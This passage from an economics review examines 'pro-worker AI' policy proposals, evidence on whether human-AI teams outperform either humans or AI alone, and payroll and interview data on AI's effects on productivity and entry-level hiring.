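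Tadepalli takes his main example, bank tellers, from Oks's *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026). Cash machines took over part of the tellers' work, yet the number of US tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) reports Bessen's explanation that banks opened more branches. Mobile banking later reduced the need for branches, and teller jobs declined.

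The cash machine and the phone were not the only causes of the rise and fall in the number of bank branches. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*, show that the US had more than 90,000 branches at the peak around 2010 and has since lost roughly 20,000. They link the closures to mobile banking, but also to the pandemic and to customers who move their money for better interest rates, and they credit deregulation with enabling the earlier expansion. Tadepalli also says that the iPhone "certainly" meets the definition of a pro-worker technology, which is debatable. It may do so for many of its users, but for bank tellers it is automation, because banking apps move transfers and deposits from tellers to software.

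Bessen's rule assumes that machines make workers more productive without replacing them completely. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can also compete with people for the new jobs. With an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. With elasticities of 4 and 8, it rises by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms expand enough to employ both people and AI. AI does about a third of the work in each case. The elasticities may not be directly comparable with Bessen's, but an elasticity above 1 evidently doesn't guarantee enough jobs for people once AI competes for the additional work.

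A better rule, from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), is that cheaper output expands an occupation when demand is elastic and technology cannot easily replace the worker. How easily it can replace the worker depends largely on what the tool can do, so Tadepalli goes too far in concluding that the effect on workers is not a property of AI.

### Is the market failing?

Even if some tools are better for workers than others, governments need a reason to intervene. Gans points out that economists favoured action on fossil fuels because nobody was paying for the pollution, and asks what the market fails to price in the case of AI. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) raises the same question and argues that government planners know too little to pick the right technologies.

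Acemoglu and colleagues' best answer concerns rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a technician earns $300 a day but could earn, and produce, only $200 in another job. A machine can do her current job for $250 a day. If her employer buys it, the employer saves $50 and she loses $100. The economy is $50 worse off, because it has spent $250 on a machine to free labour worth $200. The employer's incentive is wrong because her wage exceeds what it costs society to have her do the work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target automation at tasks with high rents.

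*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) offers another possible answer, which is lost demand. In its model, workers dismissed through automation have less to spend at all firms. Each firm that automates bears only part of this loss, so firms automate too much. More productive AI makes this worse because each firm expects to win customers from its rivals, but they all expand at once and the gains cancel out. The effect would be weaker if dismissed workers soon found other jobs, and the paper cautions that it does not show that more productive AI lowers welfare overall.

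The claims about AI developers are weaker. Leading AI companies already know how to sell automation to businesses, and start-ups often build on their platforms or hope to sell to them. Speakers at an MIT Sloan panel that included Acemoglu warned that design choices become much harder to change once many organisations have adopted a system. This would explain why a bad direction persists, but not why it was bad to begin with. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect some correction in the long run if pro-worker tools offer untapped opportunities for profit.

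They also blame an ideology, common among AI researchers, that makes surpassing people at everything the field's highest goal. But a belief is not by itself a market failure. If machines that can do this are coming soon, it is reasonable to invest little in tools that need a worker. If they are not, companies that build those tools should be able to profit from their rivals' mistake, though path dependence could slow them. The three economists think the goal is distant, partly because an autonomous system needs near-perfect reliability, while an assistant can be useful without it.

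They have little direct evidence that the market produces too few pro-worker tools, and they acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist. In the Brookings abstract, they write that the failures "lead to systematic underinvestment". The abstract of the working-paper version, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, has the more cautious "may lead to underinvestment", which fits the evidence better.

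### Which of the nine policies hold up?

Four of the nine policy directions in the paper aim to change the tools. Governments would hire AI experts, award research grants, hold prize competitions, and use their spending on health care and education to encourage pro-worker AI. Tadepalli objects that nobody can certify a tool as good for workers without knowing how it will reorganise the economy. A committee awarding a grant for More Like This could not have known whether the tool would make examiners more valuable.

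The objection is weakest in health care and education, because the government buys much of the labour as well as the tools. In the US, public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools, and government insurance pays 43 per cent of health spending. A school authority that buys software to help teachers work with small groups can also decide to hire more teachers. It could also use the software to employ fewer, but then the authority, not an unpredictable market, would be responsible. The authority would need experts who could judge the software.

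Grants can avoid the problem by paying for research on how people and AI work together, which is useful whatever happens to wages. Prizes need a target that judges can measure, so they could reward a tool that helps mechanics find more faults, but not one that will raise mechanics' wages in ten years.

The remaining five policies change incentives or the rules of the labour market, and Tadepalli finds them more coherent. Taxing labour and machines equally has the clearest justification. The US tax code taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software to replace them. If a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine costs $110, a $20 tax on the worker alone makes the firm choose the machine, even though it costs more before tax. Equal taxation corrects that price difference, as Gans asks, and no official has to decide which tools are pro-worker. Tadepalli regards all five policies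 as redistribution, but this one also stops firms from wasting money on the more expensive method.

Legal protection for workers' expertise would also make companies pay for material they often take for free, such as a translator's corrections used as training data. But good assistants learn from the same kind of material. Schneider Electric's Electrician's Assistant, one of the paper's examples of pro-worker AI, draws on problems that experienced electricians documented. If companies had to pay for every such record, such tools would become more expensive too.

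Empowerment Companion and Amazon Flex differ in how employers use them, and giving workers a say addresses that difference. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* likewise argues that institutions shape AI's effects, and calls for stronger collective bargaining. But if bargaining only raises wages, it increases the rents that make automation attractive to employers. Workers would also need a say in which systems their employer introduces.

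Stricter antitrust enforcement might give start-ups room for other business models, though they could instead compete to automate work faster. Looser occupational licensing would let nurse practitioners use AI to do some of the work that only doctors may do now. That could benefit patients and nurses, but it levels expertise, which by Acemoglu and colleagues' own classification has an unclear effect on workers. Gans remarks that doctors would hardly call it pro-worker.

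None of the nine policies would directly support people whose expertise has lost its value, except where they could charge for their data. Such support matters most when a machine does the whole job, because higher demand then doesn't bring the work back.

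## Do people working with AI do better than the AI alone?

On average, people working with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, does better alone. This is human augmentation without synergy. Synergy would require the person with AI to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In the O-ring example, the translator keeps the last task only while the product is better with her than without her. To find out whether it is, an experiment has to test the AI alone too.

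### Results from 420 papers

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, which combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If unaided translators average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, and translators with AI average 75.3, then g is 0.53.

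Overall, people with AI did better than people alone, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect size g from 0.45 to 0.61. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But only 54 of the 451 experiments also tested the AI alone. Across the 171 effect sizes from those experiments, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

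The same researchers had found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older systems that classify or predict. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and shares almost no studies with the earlier one, so the shortfall has now appeared with both older and newer systems.

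AI agents did nearly all the work in the 2026 analysis. They screened 15,495 records and kept peer-reviewed, English-language experiments that measured people's performance with and without generative AI. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on another company's model agreed with 83 per cent of the final decisions about which papers to include, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes for the 30 papers it rechecked.

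The choice of studies is a bigger concern than copying errors. Peer review takes time, so the experiments lag behind the AI systems now in use. The few that tested the AI alone may be unusual. Small experiments reported larger benefits from AI, which can mean that others with disappointing results went unpublished. Results also vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

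In both analyses, the results depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The 2026 analysis found that AI helped people most where it was better than they were. The 2024 analysis found synergy where people were better, with the combination beating both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One of the underlying studies gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks. In sorting bird photographs, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent, and people with AI 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with AI 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

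The type of task matters too. In 2024, combinations did 0.27 worse on decisions, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better on creative tasks such as writing, though that gain could be due to chance. In 2026, the AI's lead over people was mostly in decisions, and the two were about equal at creating things.

Results were also better when the person and the AI did different parts of the work, an arrangement that depends partly on interface design. In 2024, more than 95 per cent of the systems instead had the person make the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing it as a hypothesis to test.

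Neither analysis measures everything a user contributes. Researchers decide what counts as a good result, so a translator gets no credit for knowing that her client wants a clause to stay vague. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that a person and an AI can do only together. A shortfall in these experiments means the person did not improve the measured score, but they may still have had a say in the outcome.

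### Rescued errors and spoiled answers

Synergy depends on what happens when the person and the AI disagree. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the exact condition for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. Suppose that a doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final decision, and that she never departs from an answer they share. She can then change the AI's result in only two ways. She rescues an AI error when she rightly insists on her own answer, and she spoils a correct AI answer when she wrongly insists. Therefore:

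team accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases rescued − share of cases spoiled

The team beats the AI only if the doctor rescues more answers than she spoils.

Suppose an AI is right in 90 per cent of cases, a doctor is right in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. The doctor can correct the AI in at most 8 per cent of cases, where it is wrong and she is right (0.1 × 0.8), but she can wrongly overrule it in up to 18 per cent, where it is right and she is wrong (0.9 × 0.2). If she always knew which of them was right, the team would be right in 98 per cent of cases. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, it would be right in 90 + 4 − 9 = 85 per cent. That is better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone, which is the usual result in the meta-analyses.

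When the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right 18 times for every 8 times she is. To do better than the AI alone, she has to keep her right answers more than 2.25 times as often as her wrong ones (18 divided by 8). If she keeps 80 per cent of her right answers in these disagreements, she can keep at most 35 per cent of her wrong ones.

If the AI is right 99 per cent of the time, she can correct its mistakes in at most 0.8 per cent of cases, but she could replace its right answer with a wrong one in 19.8 per cent. Suppose she again keeps 80 per cent of her right answers when she and the AI disagree. She can then keep only about 3 per cent of her wrong ones before she does worse than the AI alone. Even perfect judgment about when to overrule the AI would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point.

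| AI accuracy (doctor: 80%) | Most she can rescue | Most she can spoil | Best possible team | Required ratio of right to wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, independent errors | 8% | 18% | 98% | 2.25 |
| 90%, both wrong in 6% of cases | 4% | 14% | 94% | 3.5 |
| 99%, independent errors | 0.8% | 19.8% | 99.8% | 24.75 |

(The required ratio compares how often she keeps a disputed answer when it is right with how often she does so when it is wrong.)

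The middle row is probably more realistic than the first, because people and AI often make the same mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 for questions about future events, presumably in part because surprising events make everyone wrong at once, but only 0.22 for the results of social science experiments. The paper also tested prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's, such as asking it to argue against the obvious view. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

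### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a person working with a much more capable AI does no better than the AI alone unless the person can pick out the few cases where the AI is wrong. They also suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their data support the arithmetic explanation better than the psychological one. They counted rescued and spoiled answers in seven clinical studies and found synergy in three. Doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI alone in those three studies, and less accurate in the other four.

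In one of the four failures, radiologists looking for knee injuries in MRI scans corrected 202 of the AI's errors but replaced 238 of its correct answers with wrong ones. According to the published counts, when the AI disagreed with them, they kept 91 per cent of their right answers but also 84 per cent of their wrong ones. They mostly ignored the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so their problem wasn't too much deference. In the other three failures, when the AI disagreed, doctors kept about 85 per cent of their right answers and 59 to 66 per cent of their wrong ones.

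Endoscopists who assessed growths in the bowel did better than the knee radiologists. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept 64 per cent of their right answers and 23 per cent of their wrong ones. They deferred to the AI much more than the radiologists did, mostly when their own answers were wrong. Together, the endoscopists and the AI beat the better of the two working alone by about 3 percentage points.

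In all seven studies, doctors committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them stubborn. Doctors who see the AI's answer first might defer too much. Five studies also used simulated AI. So the counts don't rule out that a strong AI makes people passive, but they show that synergy can fail even when people aren't passive.

### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

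In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran a larger experiment on what goes wrong when experts combine their own judgment with a prediction. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. (Nikhil Agarwal is not the Agrawal of the bicycle model.) The same radiologist sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also received the AI's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, or both. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that in the main version of the experiment 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, fifteen under each of the four conditions.

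The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy. Their estimates moved towards the AI's, but their diagnoses improved when the AI was confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

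Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and they treated it as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. To illustrate the second error, suppose a patient has a 20 per cent chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that quadruples the odds to 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. The AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, so it should not change her mind. If she counts it as a second piece of evidence of the same strength, she quadruples the odds again to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

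The economists prove that underweighting alone would still leave radiologists better off with AI than without it, but double counting can make them worse off. In another experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people also gave AI too little weight when it offered recommendations instead of exact probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign cases, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Radiologists would keep a role, but the AI would replace them on the cases it handled alone. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, many more patients would be better off having both.

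The experiment has two limitations. First, most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists. Second, the AI is an image classifier from 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues first released their results in 2023. A newer system might be more accurate and might also read the clinical history, which would take away the radiologists' advantage.

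### A gain of 0.4 points and a gain of 10 per cent

One way to avoid such errors is to have a computer, instead of a person, choose between the AI's answer and the human one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using rules that chose between the AI's answer and a majority vote of people based on how confident each was. The questions tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini, a 2025 model, got 68.9 per cent right and people got 49.9 per cent. The best rule for choosing between them got 69.3 per cent.

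The gain of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from chance in this study. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a perfect rule could have added at most 8.9 points. The rule missed most of these questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On deception, its confidence gave no useful information.

Xu and colleagues also showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for questions on which it had little confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7. Most of the benefit came from adopting the AI's correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, but by only 5.3 points, possibly by chance, on those it got wrong. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have caught more of the AI's errors, though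 a stronger model would leave fewer to catch.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear gain in an inventory game. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants decided how much of a product to order in each period. Unsold stock cost them money, and running out lost them sales. Each participant was assigned three products, each with a different form of help. In the version that counts as "human alone", they saw the recommendation of a standard ordering formula. In the team version, they also saw a language model's recommendation and the reasons for it.

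Teams scored 0.534 on a standardized measure of profit, compared with 0.466 for people with only the formula and 0.482 for the language model with the formula. The teams' score was also about 10 per cent higher than the 0.484 average obtained by taking the better of those two for each product. For one product, some orders never arrived. The formula kept counting them as on their way, and the language model sometimes failed to detect this, so people intervened and ordered more.

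A higher average doesn't prove that anyone working with the AI beat both their own solo score and the AI's, because weak players might have copied the AI while strong players ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore compared the distribution of team scores with the distribution of the better of each person's solo score and the AI's. If, for example, 70 per cent of these better scores are below some level but only 30 per cent of team scores are, then at least 40 per cent of people must have gained from working with the AI. By this method, at least 30 to 60 per cent of people gained, depending on the product. But the average gain per person was clearly positive for only one of the three products, and the estimate for another was slightly negative.

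The table compares these results with some of the earlier ones.

| Task | Source | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Growths in the bowel | Campagner and colleagues | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Inventory game | Baek and colleagues | 0.466 | 0.482 | 0.534 |
| Knee MRI scans | Campagner and colleagues | 76% | 80% | 77% |
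| Mixed questions | Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Fake hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The clear gains come from tasks in which the person was better than the AI or nearly as good, though the knee scans show that similar ability isn't enough. In the inventory game, unlike in the other tasks, an order can be any number, so a player can improve on the AI's recommendation without rejecting it. How much control players had also mattered. When the language model placed the orders and people could only give it guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the model alone.

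### Can people learn when to trust the AI?

Inventory players see the actual demand after each order, so they can learn when the AI's advice is good. Most experiments don't give this feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had a single session of about 30 tasks and no practice, and only ten papers included any condition with feedback on which answers were right. Berger and colleagues conclude that the meta-analysis underestimates what people could achieve with AI.

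Without feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.17. With feedback they did better by 0.12, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a shortfall of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. Explanations may only make the AI more persuasive until people can check whether it tends to be right.

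This is a reason to run better experiments, but it does not yet show that feedback produces synergy. The gain of 0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes and could be zero. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks with feedback may have suited people better in other ways. In three studies with more detailed data, they found that participants learned to follow a better AI over time if they had useful clues. But following a better AI only brings people closer to its level, and to exceed it they also have to learn when it is wrong.

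Learning to recognise an AI's errors becomes harder as the AI improves. In 30 tasks, an AI with 90 per cent accuracy makes about three errors that its user could learn from. At 99 per cent, most users would see none. They would need hundreds of cases to find out what its errors look like, and would have to maintain their own skill in the meantime. Feedback is also scarce in much professional work. A radiologist often never learns whether a diagnosis was right, and for many chest diseases no test could confirm it.

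Experience in hospitals is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used AI in their daily work to detect blood clots in the lungs. They disagreed with the AI much less often after an initial period, and then the rate levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped questioning it. Only the patients' true diagnoses could show which, because accepting a correct answer and accepting a wrong one both count as agreement.

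## What has AI done to productivity and jobs in real workplaces?

People who already have jobs mostly produce more once they work with AI, and few have lost their jobs because of it. But employers have been hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI takes over much of the work. Experiments like those with radiologists and inventory players cannot detect this drop in hiring, because the researchers decide how many people take part. Payroll records and interviews with employers can show whether firms still need as many workers when each one produces more.

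### More output per worker

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a software company that gradually gave its customer-support staff a tool that suggested replies during chats. Workers could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. A comparison of workers with and without the tool, using data on 5,172 workers, found that it raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. The least skilled and least experienced workers gained about 30 per cent, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Workers with two months' experience and the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it.

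Output clearly rose, but it is less clear that the workers' role grew. They still chose every reply, but who did the choosing mattered less because the tool had learned from past conversations what the best workers say. Newcomers could do more, and the experts' know-how became less scarce. The study does not show whether the company later needed fewer people.

At the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, AI widened what each person could contribute. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals spend a day on real product-development problems. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, and the researchers randomly chose who could use AI. Compared with the work of people alone without AI, quality was 0.24 standard deviations higher for pairs without AI, 0.37 higher for individuals with AI and 0.39 higher for pairs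 with AI.

Without AI, technical specialists mostly proposed technical solutions and commercial specialists commercial ones, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. Of these experiments, this one has the best evidence of a larger role for workers. It also gives employers a reason to want fewer of them, because adding a colleague to a person with AI raised the average score by only 0.02, although pairs with AI did produce more of the very best proposals. The experiment had no AI-only group, so the scores can't be used to measure how much the professionals themselves added.

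In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), more than 2,000 people made advertisements for a think tank, each with either another person or an AI agent as a partner. Those with an AI partner produced 50 to 60 per cent more ads per worker, depending on the version of the paper. But this measure counts only people as workers, so a person with an agent is compared with one member of a human pair. If two people make ten ads each, one person with an agent makes 15 or 16. The agent therefore made up for a little over half of the output of the colleague it replaced.

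The people with agents also edited less text themselves and delegated more. Their ads had better text but worse images. When the researchers ran them online, the ads performed about as well as those made by human pairs.

### METR's two experiments with developers

For a while, experienced software developers were the best-known exception to these gains. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has run two experiments with developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first experiment, in early 2025, 16 developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent. People can evidently misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

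The second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both could be due to chance. METR also considers them unreliable because some developers avoided working without AI. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among the participants, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

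Suppose a developer has four ten-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for two of them but makes no difference to the others. It saves her 10 of 40 hours, or 25 per cent. If she submits only the two tasks that AI doesn't help with, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, calculated a speedup of 6 per cent for all 57 developers and 12 per cent for tasks on which the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD arrived at 20 per cent by assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped with those the most. TFD acknowledges that this is only a rough illustration, because the missing data can't be calculated from the tasks that were submitted.

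Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so the hours they recorded for a task no longer measured their effort. Their role was already changing from writing code to supervising the agents that wrote it. Agents have become much better since then, so even the second experiment is a poor guide to late 2026. METR's most informative finding may be that so many developers would not work without AI, though they might refuse either because AI helps them a lot or because they have come to depend on it.

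### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a US payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed its records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that language models could take over or speed up.

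Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 per cent in the other three fifths. The number in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

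The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young people in exposed jobs quit or were dismissed less often than before, and the drop was at least as large as among young people whose jobs AI hardly affects. Base pay hardly diverged, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested whether the way people use AI matters for employment. They used Anthropic's classification of conversations with its model Claude. A conversation counts as automating if the user hands over the task, and as augmenting, or complementary, if the user works on it with the model. The table shows the change in employment associated with one standard deviation more of each type of use in an occupation, holding the other type and overall use constant.

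| Age | Automating use, early 2025 data | Complementary use, early 2025 data | Automating use, later data | Complementary use, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8%* | +1.6% | −8.4%* | −1.0% |
| 26–30 | −3.6%* | +1.0% | −4.1%* | −0.2% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4%* | −0.8% | +2.4%* |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% | −0.4% | +1.4%* |

(An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. "Early" and "later" refer to the data on AI use.)

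Automating uses of AI are associated with fewer young workers, and complementary uses with slightly more workers over 40, as one would expect if substitution and amplification had different effects on jobs. But complementary use has no clear association with employment among the young. The labels are also rough. If a translator asks for a full draft and then rewrites half of it in her word processor, the conversation looks like automation. Augmenting uses fell from 57 to 52 per cent of work on the Claude website in a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026).

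How much of the 19 per cent is due to AI remains uncertain. Higher interest rates, remote work and the slump in technology hiring don't explain it, but education might explain part of it. In a related comparison, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 per cent relative to the least exposed fifth, but only by 9 per cent after adjusting for how many workers have degrees. The 9 per cent figure is better if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but the 18 per cent figure is better if AI hurts graduates precisely because it is good at what universities teach.

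The relative decline also began in mid-2020, before ChatGPT was released. It has reached about 30 percentage points, but the first 13 only reversed a pandemic boom in jobs exposed to AI. AI is a more plausible cause of the other 17, which came after that reversal.

National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 2 points in a large government survey and 13 in the ADP sample. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were much closer, at 21 and 23 points. The evidence is therefore strongest for office work, and it would be a mistake to apply the 19 per cent figure to the whole economy.

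US government figures reported by the Daily Herald show how one occupation can hide a decline in others. Employment in 18 occupations exposed to AI fell by only 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while overall employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Excluding medical secretaries and assistants, who benefit from the growth of health care, the fall was 1.6 per cent.

### Why total employment has barely moved

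A firm that automates some tasks may need fewer people for those tasks but more people elsewhere, because it grows. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured both effects in US firms between 2010 and 2023. They predicted that demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks to AI rises, but that for a given average, demand is higher if some tasks are much more exposed than others. For example, AI might do half of every task in one ten-task job, and all of five tasks but none of the other five in another. People in the second job can spend all their time on the five tasks that AI cannot do, which is the focus mechanism of the O-ring model.

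The data supported both predictions. Within a firm, the share of staff in highly exposed occupations fell by about 14 per cent over five years. But firms that used much more AI also grew faster, and their employment rose by about 6 per cent, so the overall effect on employment was small. The study mostly covers older machine learning, not language models. Growing firms may also take customers from competitors that then shrink, so job gains at one firm may not add jobs across the economy.

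More recent totals look worse for office workers. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, compares US white-collar employment with its 2005–2019 trend. As Irwin and Brown (2026) summarize it in *1m+ missing jobs*, there are about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people who were never hired, not to layoffs.

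The 1.5 million is a departure from a trend, not an estimate of AI's effect. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The fall also began within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI could not yet have caused much of it. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) notes that the main white-collar sectors kept expanding their output as they lost jobs. AI could explain this, but firms may also have hired too many people and then managed with fewer.

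Comparing industries is more informative. In those that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. This fits the ADP data, but postings don't measure actual hiring, and the average includes the boom years.

RAISE US promotes retraining for workers affected by AI. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Several of its backers sell the technology whose effects it studies, though this doesn't make the employment figures wrong.

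### What employers say they are doing

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who left. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that contractors, especially abroad, felt the effects before employees did.

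The interviewees said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing roles around it. One approach, described in Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (2026), was to move people to tasks that "AI can't yet accomplish". In the terms of the O-ring model, these companies move their staff to the remaining bottlenecks. Those workers have larger roles until AI can do these tasks too.

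The workers received little of the gain directly. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), breaks down the uses of AI that had a clear benefit. In 55 per cent of them the company produced more, in 19 per cent it cut costs, and in 7 per cent the employee benefited directly. Only 1 per cent gave employees more free time. At one company, staff hid the ten hours a week that AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. If they had told their manager, the company would probably have taken those hours.

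Anthropic sells Claude, and the companies are its customers, so those that gained nothing from AI are less likely to be in the sample. Anthropic also benefits from a report of large gains with few layoffs. Managers may be more willing to describe a hiring plan than a dismissal. The researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy, so the two-thirds figure applies only to these 58. The study is most useful for its examples of how companies cut hiring, which payroll data can't provide.

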